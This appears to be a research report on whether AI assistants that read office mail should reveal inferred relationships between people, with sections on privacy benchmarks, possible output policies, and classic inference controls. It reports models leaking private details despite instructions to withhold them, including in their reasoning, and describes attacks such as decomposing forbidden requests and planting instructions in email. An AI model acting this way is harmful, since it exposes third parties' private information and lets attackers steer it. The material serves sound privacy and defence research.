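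### How models behave in tests

Published rules describe how a company wants its models to behave. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that the Spec is "not a claim that our models already behave this way perfectly today". Researchers have tested how models actually behave since 2023, when Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues released ConfAIde, a set of test situations based on contextual integrity. In these tests, 39% of the time, GPT-4 revealed private information that people would have kept back. The model then behind ChatGPT did so 57% of the time.

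PrivacyLens (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested models on work tasks rather than in conversation. An agent had access to material such as emails and notes and had to complete a task, such as writing a message, that did not require sharing a sensitive detail. GPT-4 leaked the detail in about 26% of cases and Meta's Llama 3 in about 39%, even with instructions to protect privacy. The models did better when the researchers asked them whether sharing the detail would be acceptable, so they could recognise the norm and still break it during a task. Similarly, a model that can recite the Model Spec may not follow it.

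*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tests models on invented users with more than 100 personal details each, which is closer to the situation of an assistant with a long memory. A given detail is necessary for some tasks and inappropriate for others. For example, a person's illness might belong in a letter to an insurer but not in one to a landlord. Some leading models revealed up to 69% of the details they should have withheld. GPT-5 revealed only 0.1% after one task, but 9.6% after 40. If each task had carried the same independent 0.1% risk, the total would have been only about 4%. Running every prompt five times raised the 40-task total to 25.1%, because the model leaked different details on different attempts.

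Because of that instability, Ana's assistant might answer a question about her colleagues discreetly when she tests it but indiscreetly the fourth time somebody asks. A company that checks each question once will underestimate how much its assistant eventually tells people.

Models can leak sensitive information even when told not to share it. *MAGPIE* (Juneja and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 200 tasks that required them to cooperate with other agents. Each agent held private information that mattered to the outcome, so it couldn't easily succeed by withholding everything. Despite explicit instructions not to share this information, GPT-5 leaked up to 35.1% of it and Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 50.7%. An assistant answering Ana's questions faces less pressure to disclose than an agent in a negotiation, but the useful answer to "who approves payments?" is also the sensitive information.

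In *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025), models that reasoned for longer gave more cautious final answers but put more private data into their reasoning. Many products store that reasoning or show it to users in some form. An assistant could therefore decline to say whether Ana and Dev are a couple but still spell out the evidence in a log that Ana's employer can read.

The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than all of these tests and may leak less, but the results still show which kinds of failure to look for.

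### The missing test

None of these tests scores inferred relationships. ConfAIde, PrivacyLens, *CIMemories* and *MAGPIE* put a sensitive fact in the material and check whether the model reveals it. An inferred relationship isn't written in the material, so this method can't test for it. The tests of inference described earlier, on photos, conversations and phone data, do measure whether a model can work out a relationship, but they would give a lower score to a model that declined to guess.

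The nearest exception is Patil and colleagues' experiment with harmless tables, which also measured how often the agents blocked the sensitive conclusion. Agents that only reasoned step by step blocked it about 39% of the time. Agents that also tried to model the asker's intentions blocked it up to 97% of the time, but they refused legitimate requests more often. Agents that pooled what each had been asked and voted on whether to answer struck the best balance, scoring 79.8% on a measure that counted both failures to block and refusals of legitimate requests.

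These conclusions were about individuals, not relationships. Ana's assistant has an advantage over Patil's agents because it reads the whole mailbox. It doesn't need to guess what someone else could assemble from its answers, and it has usually drawn the conclusion itself by the time it has to decide whether to share it. But it has no other agents to outvote it.

A suitable test would not be hard to build. Researchers could invent an office, scatter the evidence for each relationship across several messages, and have different people ask about it, such as Ana, her successor, a supplier and someone with a stolen password. Some relationships would be ordinary (who approves payments), others would be delicate (who is close to whom), and a few would be false leads like the shift rota. The score would have to count wrongful refusals as well as wrongful answers. If 80 of 100 questions were legitimate,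 a model that refused all 100 would get the top score on a test that measured only leaks, despite wrongly refusing 80 questions. This risk is real, since *CIMemories* found that models that leaked less were often worse at the tasks, and that instructions to protect privacy tended to make them share everything or nothing.

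## What could an output policy require, and what would it cost?

Any rule that stops an assistant from stating harmful conclusions about relationships will also stop some useful ones. How much that matters depends on what people need such conclusions for.

### Work that needs relational inference

Finding the right colleague is probably the most common need. An organisation chart shows who manages whom but seldom who understands the budget spreadsheet, and a new employee who guesses wrong wastes two people's time. Someone taking over a job needs similar information. Ana's successor has to learn which suppliers expect an answer by Friday and whom to chase when Ben is away, and Ana may never have written this down because she does it without thinking.

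Journalists infer relationships from public records. Many countries publish the names of company directors, and a reporter can combine the entries to find companies that share them. Let B(p, i) equal 1 if person p sits on the board of company i, and 0 otherwise. The number of directors that companies i and j have in common is then

Σ B(p, i) × B(p, j), added up over all people p.

No entry in the register contains this number, so a link between a bank and a builder that borrows from it is a derived relational inference, which the public may benefit from knowing. The most likely error is treating two people with the same name as one person, which can make unrelated companies look connected.

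The best-documented use is in email security. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (Ho, Cidon and colleagues, 2019) describes a detector for phishing sent from hijacked accounts, built using 113 million employee emails. The detector compares the recipients of each new email with the recipients of every email that employees sent in the previous month. It scores the similarity of two groups as the number of people in both divided by the number in at least one. If Ana writes to Ben, Chloe and Dev, and the closest earlier email went to Ben and Chloe, the score is 2/3. An email to 40 people who have never received the same message scores close to zero. The detector also counts recipients, looks for phrases common in phishing and checks how obscure the links are.

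In a test on 87 million emails, the detector caught 96 of 110 known attacks (87%), including 49 that no employee had reported. It raised fewer than four false alarms per million emails. About three in four of its alerts were false because attacks are so rare. But 82 of the 92 organisations had ten or fewer false alarms in four months, which a person could easily check.

The detector gave the recipient comparison, its relationship signal, only 17% of the weight, compared with 42% for links and 34% for the number of recipients. It would probably miss the thief who matters most to Ana's company, one who uses her account to write only to Ben. Those emails would look like Ana's on an ordinary day, whereas 95% of the hijacked accounts that guided the detector's design had written to at least 25 people.

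Newer systems rely more on relationships. *Filter-then-Verify* (2026) models who writes to whom, when and how often, and looks for breaks in the pattern, though its test used old Enron email with invented attacks added. *LEGION* (2026) describes a 19-step routine for investigating a phishing alert. One step profiles each outside sender by number of messages and spread of recipients, and another finds everyone that sender wrote to in the past week. None of these systems has to tell anyone who is close to whom, so a rule about an assistant's answers would affect them only when an analyst asked an assistant a question.

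### Six possible policies

The simplest policy is to have no special rule, so the assistant states whatever it can work out from the records it is allowed to read. Microsoft largely runs Copilot this way. Copilot uses only data the user can already open, which includes information about relationships between users. The protection comes from limits on what Copilot can read, and Microsoft's general content filters aren't aimed at relationships.

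At the other extreme, the assistant could decline any question about how people relate to each other. No company seems to have gone that far, but Microsoft has done something similar in Teams, its meeting and chat software. In December 2024 it let administrators stop Copilot from answering questions about participants' emotions or requests to judge them. MSPoweruser's *Copilot in Teams to get new policy* quotes Microsoft as saying that the setting restricts "inferences or evaluations about people or groups". Office 365 for IT Pros' *Teams Suppresses Sentiments in Meeting Chats* (2026) reports that a consolidation due to finish in March 2026 extended the block to every Teams user, and supports the change. The block would probably cover "does Ben resent Chloe?" but not "who approves payments?"

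A third approach, from computer security, gives an answer the same protection as its most restricted source. Researchers call it information-flow control. Every record carries a label saying who may see it, and *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) gives each model response the labels of everything the model received. *SPA* (2026) applies the same principle to each step of an agent's plan, and checks the labels again before displaying anything. If R(m) is the set of people who may see message m, the people who may see an answer based on messages 1 to n are

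R(m₁) ∩ R(m₂) ∩ … ∩ R(mₙ),

meaning only those who may see all of them. Ana and Ben may see their own exchange, and Chloe may see only the two messages from week 4. "Ben approves payments and Chloe covers for him" can therefore go to Ana or Ben but not to Chloe, who is the person doing the covering.

An assistant could instead apply Nissenbaum's contextual integrity, as OpenAI's latest Model Spec does, and decide based on whose information it is, who is asking and why.

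An assistant could also answer but show its evidence and uncertainty, and never rank people. Monteiro and colleagues argue for showing evidence because their participants used the messages behind an inference to judge whether it was a misreading or made up. Copilot already refers users to source documents where it can. The ban on rankings is close to Anthropic's restriction on scoring people's trustworthiness, but it would cover relationships as well as personal traits.

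Finally, the assistant could ask a mailbox's owner before sharing anything derived from it with somebody else. Monteiro's participants wanted this for outside companies, and one said that OpenAI "always must ask you".

### The same six requests

To compare the policies, suppose the employer has connected its assistant to all staff mail and calendars. Otherwise a limit on reading would settle several cases before any output policy applied. Staff can also see each other's calendars, as in many offices. The assistant then receives these requests:

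- A new employee asks whom to ask about budgets. The evidence is in colleagues' mail, where Gita answers most budget questions.
- A user asks which of their contacts have stopped replying to them.
- A manager asks who has been talking to the union representative. The evidence is in the open calendars.
- Someone uploads a stranger's mailbox and asks who approves payments.
- A security analyst asks which messages break the office's normal patterns.
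- A journalist asks for a map of directors who sit on more than one board, using public registers.

A sensible assistant would answer four of these and refuse the manager and the person with the stranger's mailbox.

| Policy | Budgets | Stopped replying | Union | Stranger's mailbox | Unusual messages | Directors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible result | Answer | Answer | Refuse | Refuse | Answer | Answer |
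| No special rule | Answers | Answers | Answers | Answers | Answers | Answers |
| Refuse the category | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Most restricted source | Refuses | Answers | Answers | Answers | Answers the analyst only | Answers |
| Whose data, who asks, why | Answers | Answers | Refuses | Refuses, if it knows whose mailbox it is | Answers | Answers |
| Evidence, no rankings | Answers | Answers | Answers | Answers | Answers, without ranking senders | Answers |
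| Ask the mailbox owner | Answers if colleagues agree | Answers | Refuses unless staff agree | Answers if the uploader agrees | Waits for every owner | Answers |

The two refusals in the top row are debatable. An executor sorting out a dead relative's affairs or a lawyer investigating fraud may have good reason to upload somebody else's mailbox, and researchers have used Enron employees' mailboxes for years. The manager might only want to know whom to invite to a pay negotiation, although they could ask the union.

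### Wrong answers and wrong refusals

With no special rule, the assistant gives two wrong answers and no wrong refusals. Limiting it to what the user can already open, as Copilot does, wouldn't prevent either wrong answer, because the manager can already open the calendars and the uploader already has the file. That limit would also make the budget answer worse, because a new employee with an empty mailbox can open very little.

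Refusing the whole category produces the opposite result, with four wrong refusals and no wrong answers. Whether that is worth it depends on how rare the bad requests are. Suppose staff ask 10,000 relationship questions a year, ten of them come from thieves, and each legitimate answer saves five minutes. Refusing everything wastes about 830 hours, or roughly $33,000 at $40 an hour, so it pays off only if answering a thief would cause more than about $3,300 of harm on average. The invented figures for mailbox hijackers in the uplift example give a slightly higher amount, $3,690 per attempt. If only one question in 10,000 came from a thief, the refusals would cost nine times what they saved. This calculation counts only money, so it leaves out the union organisers.

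Giving an answer the same restrictions as its most restricted source can wrongly block both access and sharing. The new employee gets nothing, because the evidence is in messages between other people. The analyst gets an answer but can't warn the staff at risk, because only the security team may see all the evidence behind it. Someone would have to lift the restriction by hand.

The restrictions also spread quickly. If 5% of an office's messages are confidential and the assistant reads 50 to answer a question, there is a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) that it reads at least one confidential message, which would make the answer confidential too. The 2025 paper on information-flow control describes one remedy, which is to find the messages that influenced the response and generate it again from those alone. With five such messages, the chance falls to 23%. But *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*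 (2026) describes tracking labels through a language model as an open problem. For now, the safe assumption is that an answer carries the labels of all its inputs, though the same paper warns that conservative restrictions can stop agents from completing legitimate tasks.

The wrong answer to the manager is more serious because it comes from the rule itself, so better tracking wouldn't fix it. The rule gives combined information the strictest label among its sources. Every calendar entry is open to all staff, so the list of people who had lunch with the union representative is open too. But an inference can be more sensitive than any of its sources, as with Patil and colleagues' tables. American secrecy rules handle this by letting officials classify a combination separately. An employer would need a similar rule and someone to decide which combinations matter.

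The contextual policy gets every request in the table right, partly because the request descriptions include the facts it needs. A real assistant may not know that the mailbox belongs to a stranger, and the uploader can say it is their own.

An output policy would also require the assistant to judge what people consider appropriate, and there is some evidence that models do this badly. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Yi and colleagues, *Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies*, 2026) compared models' judgments with those of 500 people who had said which uses of their smart-speaker data they accepted. Working from their general knowledge of privacy norms, the models scored an F-measure of only 27% to 49% on the requests people would have allowed. On the requests people would have refused, they scored 73% to 78%, below the roughly 79% that refusing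 every request would have scored.

People disagree about smart speakers, so no general norm could have matched everyone. Norms about office relationships might be more uniform. To find out, researchers would have to ask the people being discussed as well as the people asking. *It's My Agent, Not Me* (2025) has a suitable design. Participants judged the same disclosure from the position of the sender, the recipient or the person it concerned (Ben's position here), with either a human or an AI assistant sharing the information.

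Showing evidence makes wrong conclusions easier to catch. One of Monteiro's participants complained that ChatGPT treated something mentioned once as "a large core memory", and a visible count of one message would have exposed the problem. But evidence doesn't prevent the two harmful answers, and it makes them more useful, since the manager gets the dates of the lunches and the thief can check the approver's name before writing to him. For the new employee, the evidence is other people's messages, which may reveal more than the answer does. An answer like "Gita answered eight of the last nine budget questions" is a reasonable compromise because it shows how strong the evidence is without quoting the messages.

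The ban on rankings has a good statistical justification. Suppose ten colleagues each answer 80% of Ana's messages in the long run, and she has sent 20 to each. By chance alone, the colleague who has answered the most will typically have answered five or six more than the one who has answered the fewest. A ranking would present somebody as the worst colleague when all ten are equally responsive. But a complete ban would also block useful answers. A security analyst with 300 unusual messages needs to know which sender to look at first, and naming Gita ranks her above the other senders. The rule would have to allow naming the best match for a task while forbidding ranked lists of people.

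### Asking people first

Asking the mailbox owner for permission works in the manager's case, because the staff would have to agree and would learn that somebody had asked. It fails for the stranger's mailbox, since the only person available to ask is the uploader. It is nearly useless to the analyst, who would have to wait for 200 people to reply. If one of the accounts has been hijacked, the assistant would be asking the hijacker for permission to investigate.

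For ordinary cases, such as a reply to a supplier, the policy depends on whether people notice a problem when the assistant shows them a draft. Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, tested this with 300 American adults. Each read one of six situations, such as replying to a friend about a job, and wrote a message. They then saw an AI agent's draft and said whether they preferred their own message, preferred the agent's or liked both. The researchers had picked drafts that contained sensitive details, such as another candidate's traumatic experience, but didn't mention privacy until after the choice. Participants then rated how harmful disclosing each detail would be.

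In their own messages, people included on average 15.7% of the details they later called harmful. The versions they accepted included 55.0%. This counts "both look good" as accepting the agent's draft, which is fair if the draft is sent unless someone objects. Counting only people who preferred the agent's version gives 38.4%, still more than double the rate in their own messages.

Only 85 of the 300 participants (28%) rejected the draft because they noticed the privacy problem. Most of the others judged it on things like tone and wording. Every draft in the experiment leaked private information, so the results don't show how often a typical assistant would cause harm, but they do show that a person reading a well-written draft is a weak safeguard. Participants also wrote their own version first, which may have made them more alert than someone who glances at a screen and presses "send".

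Frequent prompts have their own problems. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports about agents and files. Whether or how users reviewed the agent's actions played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what would happen.

An obvious remedy is to let people set rules in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three arrangements with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group was asked to approve every action, another was asked only about actions a model had flagged, and the third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action.

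People who were asked to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven excessive ones. The rate was 53.9% for people who saw only the actions a model flagged, and about 40% for people who set standing rules. The people who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which mostly postponed the decision, and when asked they said yes more often than the other groups did.

One of the excessive actions, reading the user's private messages, went ahead for 12 of the 34 people who approved everything (35%) and 19 of the 35 who set rules (54%), even though ten of those 35 had banned access to private data outright. Setting a rule may have made people feel already protected, but this is a guess. Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group later, without random assignment, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

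Other researchers try to reduce the number of prompts by predicting what the user would say. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, collected 205 people's decisions about sharing data with an assistant and trained a program to predict them. Its predictions were right 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% when it skipped low-confidence cases. Accuracy was 66.9% with no history for a person, and about 11 points higher with one to four earlier requests.

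Flemings and colleagues wanted a system that could also explain itself. Theirs, called ARIEL, first has a language model arrange the user's past decisions into ladders, such as types of data from least to most sensitive. One user's ladder put "contact information and social connections" on the fourth of six rungs, below location and health. A new request R is then compared with each past request R′ that differs from it in only one respect, such as the recipient. The system copies an earlier decision in two cases:

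- The user refused R′, and R is at least as sensitive.
- The user allowed R′, and R is no more sensitive.

For example, someone who let a bank have their full social security number to open an account would presumably let it have part of the number for the same purpose. If several past decisions apply, the system follows the majority. If none applies or they tie, it asks the user.

With GPT-5 as the language model, ARIEL scored 87.4% on the smart-speaker requests people would have allowed, compared with 79.0% for giving the model the person's past decisions. But ARIEL handed 1,190 of the 5,000 requests (24%) back to the user. The simpler method scored 85.7% on the requests ARIEL decided, so most of the improvement came from choosing which requests to hand back. In a second dataset, about student records, ARIEL handed back 47%.

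That is still useful, because an assistant that asks at the right times is better than one that guesses. But the work assumes nobody is trying to trick the system, and it doesn't cover new users who have made no decisions yet. The decisions also came from one-off surveys, and some people contradicted themselves. In a review of 20 of the system's mistakes, ten came from badly built ladders, often because a type of recipient, such as a housemate, appeared only once or twice in the person's history.

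All these methods learn what the user wants. In both of ARIEL's datasets, the data was about the person it belonged to, but "Ben approves payments" is about Ben and would come from Ana's mailbox. Ana's past choices are poor evidence of what Ben wants. Zhang and colleagues found that people rated some disclosures about others, such as a therapist's public post about a patient's recovery, as less harmful than disclosures about themselves.

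The assistant could also ask the third parties. This would work well for Gita, who could say whether she minds getting budget questions, but badly for a quarrel. If the assistant asked Ben and Chloe whether it could tell Ana that they had fallen out, both would learn that Ana had been wondering.

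## Can a rule about outputs be enforced?

An output policy works only if refusing to answer a question keeps the answer secret. Designers of statistical databases have worked on this problem for about fifty years. A hospital or census office may want researchers to learn totals and averages from its records without learning anything about any one person, so its software answers some questions and refuses others. That software is much simpler than a language model, yet its refusals often failed to keep the answers secret.

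### Two permitted totals

A common rule was to refuse any question about too few people. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed that people can nearly always get round such a rule with arithmetic. Its example is an invented college with 12 employees, whose database gives total salaries only for groups of two to ten people. Without the upper limit, someone could subtract the total for 11 employees from the total for all 12 and learn the remaining person's salary. Dodd is the only woman who is a professor of computer science, so the database refuses to give the total for female computer science professors.

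| Question | People in the group | Total salary |
|---|---|---|
| All women | 5 | $90,000 |
| All women except computer science professors | 4 | $75,000 |
| Women who are computer science professors | 1 | Refused |

The database allows the first two questions, and the difference between their answers is Dodd's salary, $15,000. Denning and colleagues call the group of four a tracker because it helps the asker track Dodd down.

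That tracker works only for Dodd, but a general tracker works for everyone in the database. If the database has n people and the smallest permitted group is k, any group T of between 2k and n − 2k people will do. Here that means four to eight people, so the seven men qualify. If q(X) is the total salary of group X, the total for a forbidden small group C is

q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − q(everyone).

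Together, the first two totals count members of C twice and everyone else once, so subtracting the total for everyone leaves the total for C. For Dodd, this gives 119 + 90 − 194 = 15, or $15,000. The database would block a query for the total of all 12 salaries, but the asker can get it by adding the men's total to the women's. Almost every database has a general tracker, and it is usually easy to find. Denning and colleagues concluded that a database can't give exact statistics about any group the asker chooses and also keep individual records completely secret.

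The same arithmetic works on relationships. Suppose an assistant won't say how many messages Ana exchanged with any one colleague but will give totals for two or more. It reports that over the six weeks she exchanged 50 messages with Ben, Chloe and Dev, and 22 with Ben and Chloe. By subtracting, the asker learns that she exchanged 28 with Dev, which is the misleading number the rule was meant to hide, and doesn't see the shift rota that explains it.

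Relationships can be even easier to work out than salaries, because many of them are yes-or-no facts. Shmatikov, in *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides, gives three equations that show why. Applied to Ana's office, they might be these counts of who can approve payments:

- exactly one of Ben, Dev and Gita
- exactly one of Chloe and Gita
- exactly one of Chloe and Dev

The last two counts mean that Dev and Gita are either both approvers or both not. If both were, the first count would be at least two. So neither is, and the approvers are Ben and Chloe. If the three totals had been amounts of money, many combinations would have fitted them.

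### Why refusals leak

Ordinary access controls can't stop this because they check each request separately. Even controls that label where information came from have "no notion of a history of information already given out", according to *Secure Databases* (1979). The labels described in the last section, which give an answer the same restrictions as its sources, share this limitation.

An obvious remedy is auditing, in which the software records its earlier answers and refuses a question if the new answer, combined with the old ones, would reveal something forbidden. But the refusal itself can reveal the secret. In one of Shmatikov's examples, a database holds three secret numbers and reports that they add up to 15. The asker then requests the largest of the three, and the database refuses. If the largest were 9, the answer would be safe, because the asker wouldn't know which number it was.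 The answer would reveal all three numbers only if the largest were 5, since all three must then be 5, so the asker can work them out from the refusal.

In *Simulatable auditing*, Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005) proposed an auditor that decides whether to refuse using only what the asker already knows, which is the earlier questions and answers and the new question. In the example, it would refuse to give the largest number whatever the three numbers were, because the answer would expose one of the possible sets that add up to 15. The asker could have predicted the refusal, so it reveals nothing. But the auditor also refuses when the numbers are 2, 4 and 9, even though the answer would have been harmless. Later work, such as *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat*, applies auditing that avoids this leak to mixtures of sums, maximums, minimums and other statistics.

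An assistant can easily make the same mistake. If it replies "there's no sign of that" when two colleagues don't seem to be a couple, but declines to discuss the matter when they do, anyone who has asked about a few pairs will know what a refusal means. To avoid this, the assistant has to refuse the question about every pair, whatever the records show. It then can't clear Ana and Dev, even if it has found the rota.

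This rules out some policies that sound reasonable, such as withholding a conclusion about two people only when the evidence for it is strong. A rule based on who is asking and what kind of question it is can be simulatable. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), on assistants that deal with outsiders for their users, also defines leaks broadly, counting revealing edits and confirming or denying a sensitive fact as disclosure. For example, if an assistant removes only Dev's name from a list of Ana's colleagues, a reader may wonder why.

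### Adding random error

Software can also answer every question but add small errors, called noise, to the answers. Denning and Schlorer, in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, describe this method as a way to protect individuals. Differential privacy, a standard introduced in 2006, measures how much protection the noise gives.

Applied to a social graph, it compares two versions of the graph, G and G′, that differ by one link. For example, Ben approves Ana's payments in one version and not in the other. A program M that adds random error is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair of graphs and every set S of possible answers,

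Pr[M(G) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(G′) ∈ S].

Any answer the asker receives would have been almost as likely if the link had been different. A smaller ε gives more protection.

Suppose ε = 1, so that e^ε is about 2.72, and someone asks how many working relationships there are in an office of 200 people. The true number is 600. Adding or removing one link changes the count by one, so the program can meet the standard by adding random error with an average size of one. The asker gets an answer such as 599 or 602, which is good enough for almost any purpose, and learns almost nothing about Ben.

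If Ana asks whether Ben approves her payments, the same standard lets the program answer correctly at most e/(1 + e) of the time, or 73%. If she asks which of six colleagues approves them, and the program has to protect each possible approver equally well, it can correctly name Ben at most e/(e + 5) of the time, or 35%, so it would send her to the wrong person about two-thirds of the time.

Better engineering can't fix this, because differential privacy requires that no single link has much influence on the answer, and "who approves payments?" is a question about a single link. Setting ε to 5 would make the program right 97% of the time, but a thief using Ana's account would get equally accurate answers.

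Repeated questions also weaken the protection. If the program gave nine fresh answers to the yes-or-no question, each right 73% of the time, the majority would be right about 93% of the time. To prevent this, the program would have to repeat its first answer or limit the number of questions. Noisy answers suit a company that wants to know how well its departments communicate, but they are nearly useless to a clerk with an urgent payment.

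### When the derived answer is the safe part

de Montjoye, Shmueli and colleagues (2014), in *openPDS*, started from the opposite assumption, that raw records are the danger and derived answers are fairly safe. Their system keeps a person's phone metadata in a store that the person controls. A music service that wants to suit its songs to what the user is doing doesn't receive the user's location history. It installs a small program inside the store, which reads the data there and sends back only the name of the next song. The researchers call this part of the system SafeAnswers.

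This is a good design when the answer contains much less than the records and the recipient would otherwise get all of them. It could help the new employee in the last section, who needs to know that Gita answers budget questions but shouldn't read her mail. A rule that restricted every derived answer would block that one, and the employer might then give the new employee access to the mail, which is worse for Gita.

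But a short answer can still be harmful, as the system's first field study shows. The study used phones to follow people with and without conditions such as depression for a month, and tried to reproduce their diagnoses from their speech and social behaviour. A diagnosis is only a word or two, but most people would rather reveal a week of their phone's movements than a diagnosis. The short answer "Ben approves, Chloe covers" is a similar case.

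SafeAnswers also has two features that an office assistant lacks. First, the data in the store is mostly about the person who controls it, whereas Ana's mailbox also contains Ben's half of their correspondence. Second, each installed program answers a fixed question, which the user can check, along with some sample answers, before agreeing. Nobody can check every question that someone might ask an assistant in plain English. An employer could still borrow the idea by approving a short list of questions, such as "who handles this topic?", and having a separate program answer them from everyone's mail.

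de Montjoye and colleagues recognised that answers can add up. They warn that services might combine several harmless answers, ask too many questions or work together, and that a refusal can itself be informative. Their suggestions include noise, and alarms for sudden changes in behaviour, such as a service that used to check the user's location three times a day and now checks it every minute.

### Harmless answers that add up

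Answers from several agents can also reveal a relationship when combined. One agent might report that the person who approves payments has staff number 4071, and another that staff number 4071 belongs to Ben.

In their experiment with harmless tables, Patil and colleagues tested defences against this in 119 scenarios. They gave the asker a correct plan for combining the answers, so the results show how the agents cope with a well-prepared asker. The results below are for two of the three models they used as defenders. "Blocked" is the share of harmful combinations the agents prevented, and "allowed" is the share of harmless ones that succeeded.

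| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro blocked | Gemini 2.5 Pro allowed | GPT-5 blocked | GPT-5 allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning step by step | 34.1% | 65.9% | 70.5% | 63.6% |
| Also knowing which combinations are sensitive, and past questions | 39.1% | 73.9% | 92.1% | 64.0% |
| Also estimating what the asker knows and wants | 96.6% | 52.9% | 94.2% | 61.6% |
| Pooling past questions and voting | 89.9% | 69.7% | 88.0% | 66.3% |

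Harmless requests failed about a third of the time even without a defence, so the agents weren't very useful to begin with. Estimating the asker's intentions lowered Gemini's success rate on these requests by another 13 points, but GPT-5's by only two. Knowing the sensitive combinations and past questions greatly improved GPT-5's blocking but barely helped Gemini, which suggests that a record of past questions is useful only to a model that can reason well about it. Stronger models may therefore need less elaborate defences.

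Even so, Patil and colleagues found that the best arrangement blocked the harmful combination and allowed the harmless one in only 61.8% of matched pairs. Every defence except plain reasoning also depended on a list of sensitive combinations. Somebody in Ana's office would have to write that list, and might not think to include payment emails and holiday dates.

Later papers study other routes. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) examines a single agent that combines results from several tools, such as a calendar and a contact list, during an ordinary task. This setup is much closer to Ana's assistant.

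Asif and Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, study a chain of N agents in which each passes its output to the next. If agent i's output reveals at most εᵢ bits about that agent's own secret, they prove that the final answer reveals at most

Σ 2^(N − i) × εᵢ, added up over all the agents.

For five agents with a limit of 0.1 bits each, the total is (16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1) × 0.1 = 3.1 bits, more than the 2.6 bits needed to pick one approver out of six. They conclude that limits on each agent can't guarantee the privacy of the whole system.

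The doubling is probably too pessimistic. Asif and Amiri assume that the agents' secrets are independent and that each agent sees only the previous agent's output, not its secret. If the public material the agents read reveals nothing about the secrets either, the data-processing inequality means that passing a message along can't add information about earlier secrets. Each agent then adds at most its own 0.1 bits, for a total of at most 0.5 bits. Leakage grew with the length of the chain in their experiments, but both formulas predict that. The more serious problem is that secrets in an office aren't independent, and someone may see several agents' answers, not just the last one, as in the staff number example.

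Information can also leak without appearing in the answer. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) tested agents that answer questions using both a company's private documents and the web. An observer who saw only the agents' web searches tried to work out what the documents contained. For example, an agent might search for a shop's growth in online traffic in 2020 and then for something else that grew by 15%, which suggests that 15% was the shop's figure. Instructions to protect privacy had inconsistent effects, and training a model only to do the task better increased leakage. When the researchers also penalised leaks during training, the share of tasks in which a small model leaked something fell from 34.0% to 6.5%, and its accuracy rose from 48.7% to 58.1%.

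That is encouraging, because the model leaked less without becoming less useful. But the secrets were business facts, the model was small, and the training penalised the same kind of leak that the test measured. Nobody has shown that such training would teach a model which relationships not to reveal.

*AgentLeak* (2026) examined systems in which a coordinating agent gives work to others. It found that checking only the final output misses most privacy violations, because they occur in places such as the agents' messages to each other and their shared memory. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) argues that earlier defences check whether information is sensitive but don't take into account who is about to receive it. It proposes filtering by recipient, which would bring these defences closer to contextual integrity.

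Someone may be allowed to read every record, but deciding whether they may also see the combined result is "genuinely unsolved in the general case", according to *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026). The paper cites an attack that broke forbidden requests into harmless-looking parts and succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios.

### Who is asking, and why

Rules based on who is asking and why depend on facts that an assistant can't check by reading a message, because Ana and a thief using her account can type the same words.

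Suppose, as in the last section, that ten in 10,000 relationship questions come from thieves, and that 95% of honest users and 90% of thieves give a plausible reason when the assistant asks for one. A plausible reason then leaves the chance that the asker is a thief almost unchanged, at about 0.1%. Now suppose the sign-in system reports an unfamiliar device for half of the thieves and 1% of honest users. That report raises the chance to about 5%, which is enough to justify asking for a second proof of identity. These figures are invented, but any fact that the asker can't easily fake will be better evidence than a reason they can make up.

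Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that neither a prompt nor a model's training can be the final means of enforcing a rule. Training makes models propose forbidden actions less often, but it doesn't work every time and leaves no record of the decision. They add that a system that can't reliably establish a request's purpose will either refuse too much or rely on information from "the very model it governs". A contextual policy that lets the assistant decide whether Ana's reason is genuine relies on the model in this way.

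### Controls outside the model

The alternative is to have separate software approve or block what the assistant does. Surapani and colleagues compare six places to put such a check. A check close to the data is harder to bypass than one close to the model, but it has less information about the task. For instance, a mail server can refuse to hand over a message, but it can't detect that the assistant is requesting the message to work out who has fallen out with whom.

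Access rights are the firmest control, since an assistant can't draw conclusions from mail it can't open. But they can't prevent every inference. Ana needs her own mail, and that mail is enough to identify Ben as the approver. Narrower rights would help in some cases. For example, an assistant summarising invoices could have access only to invoices, and only during that task. According to Surapani and colleagues, the big cloud companies' permission systems can restrict which kinds of tool an agent uses, but can't limit the agent to uses that serve the user's task.

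Separate software can also check the order of actions. Reading a private file and sending an email may each be harmless, but sending the email after reading the file may leak its contents. If the software stops an assistant from sending anything outside the company once it has read mail from strangers, an attacker who plants instructions in an email can't have the approver's name sent back. The software doesn't have to recognise the name as sensitive or understand relationships. This is probably the most dependable protection against that kind of attacker, though it would also interrupt ordinary replies to suppliers.

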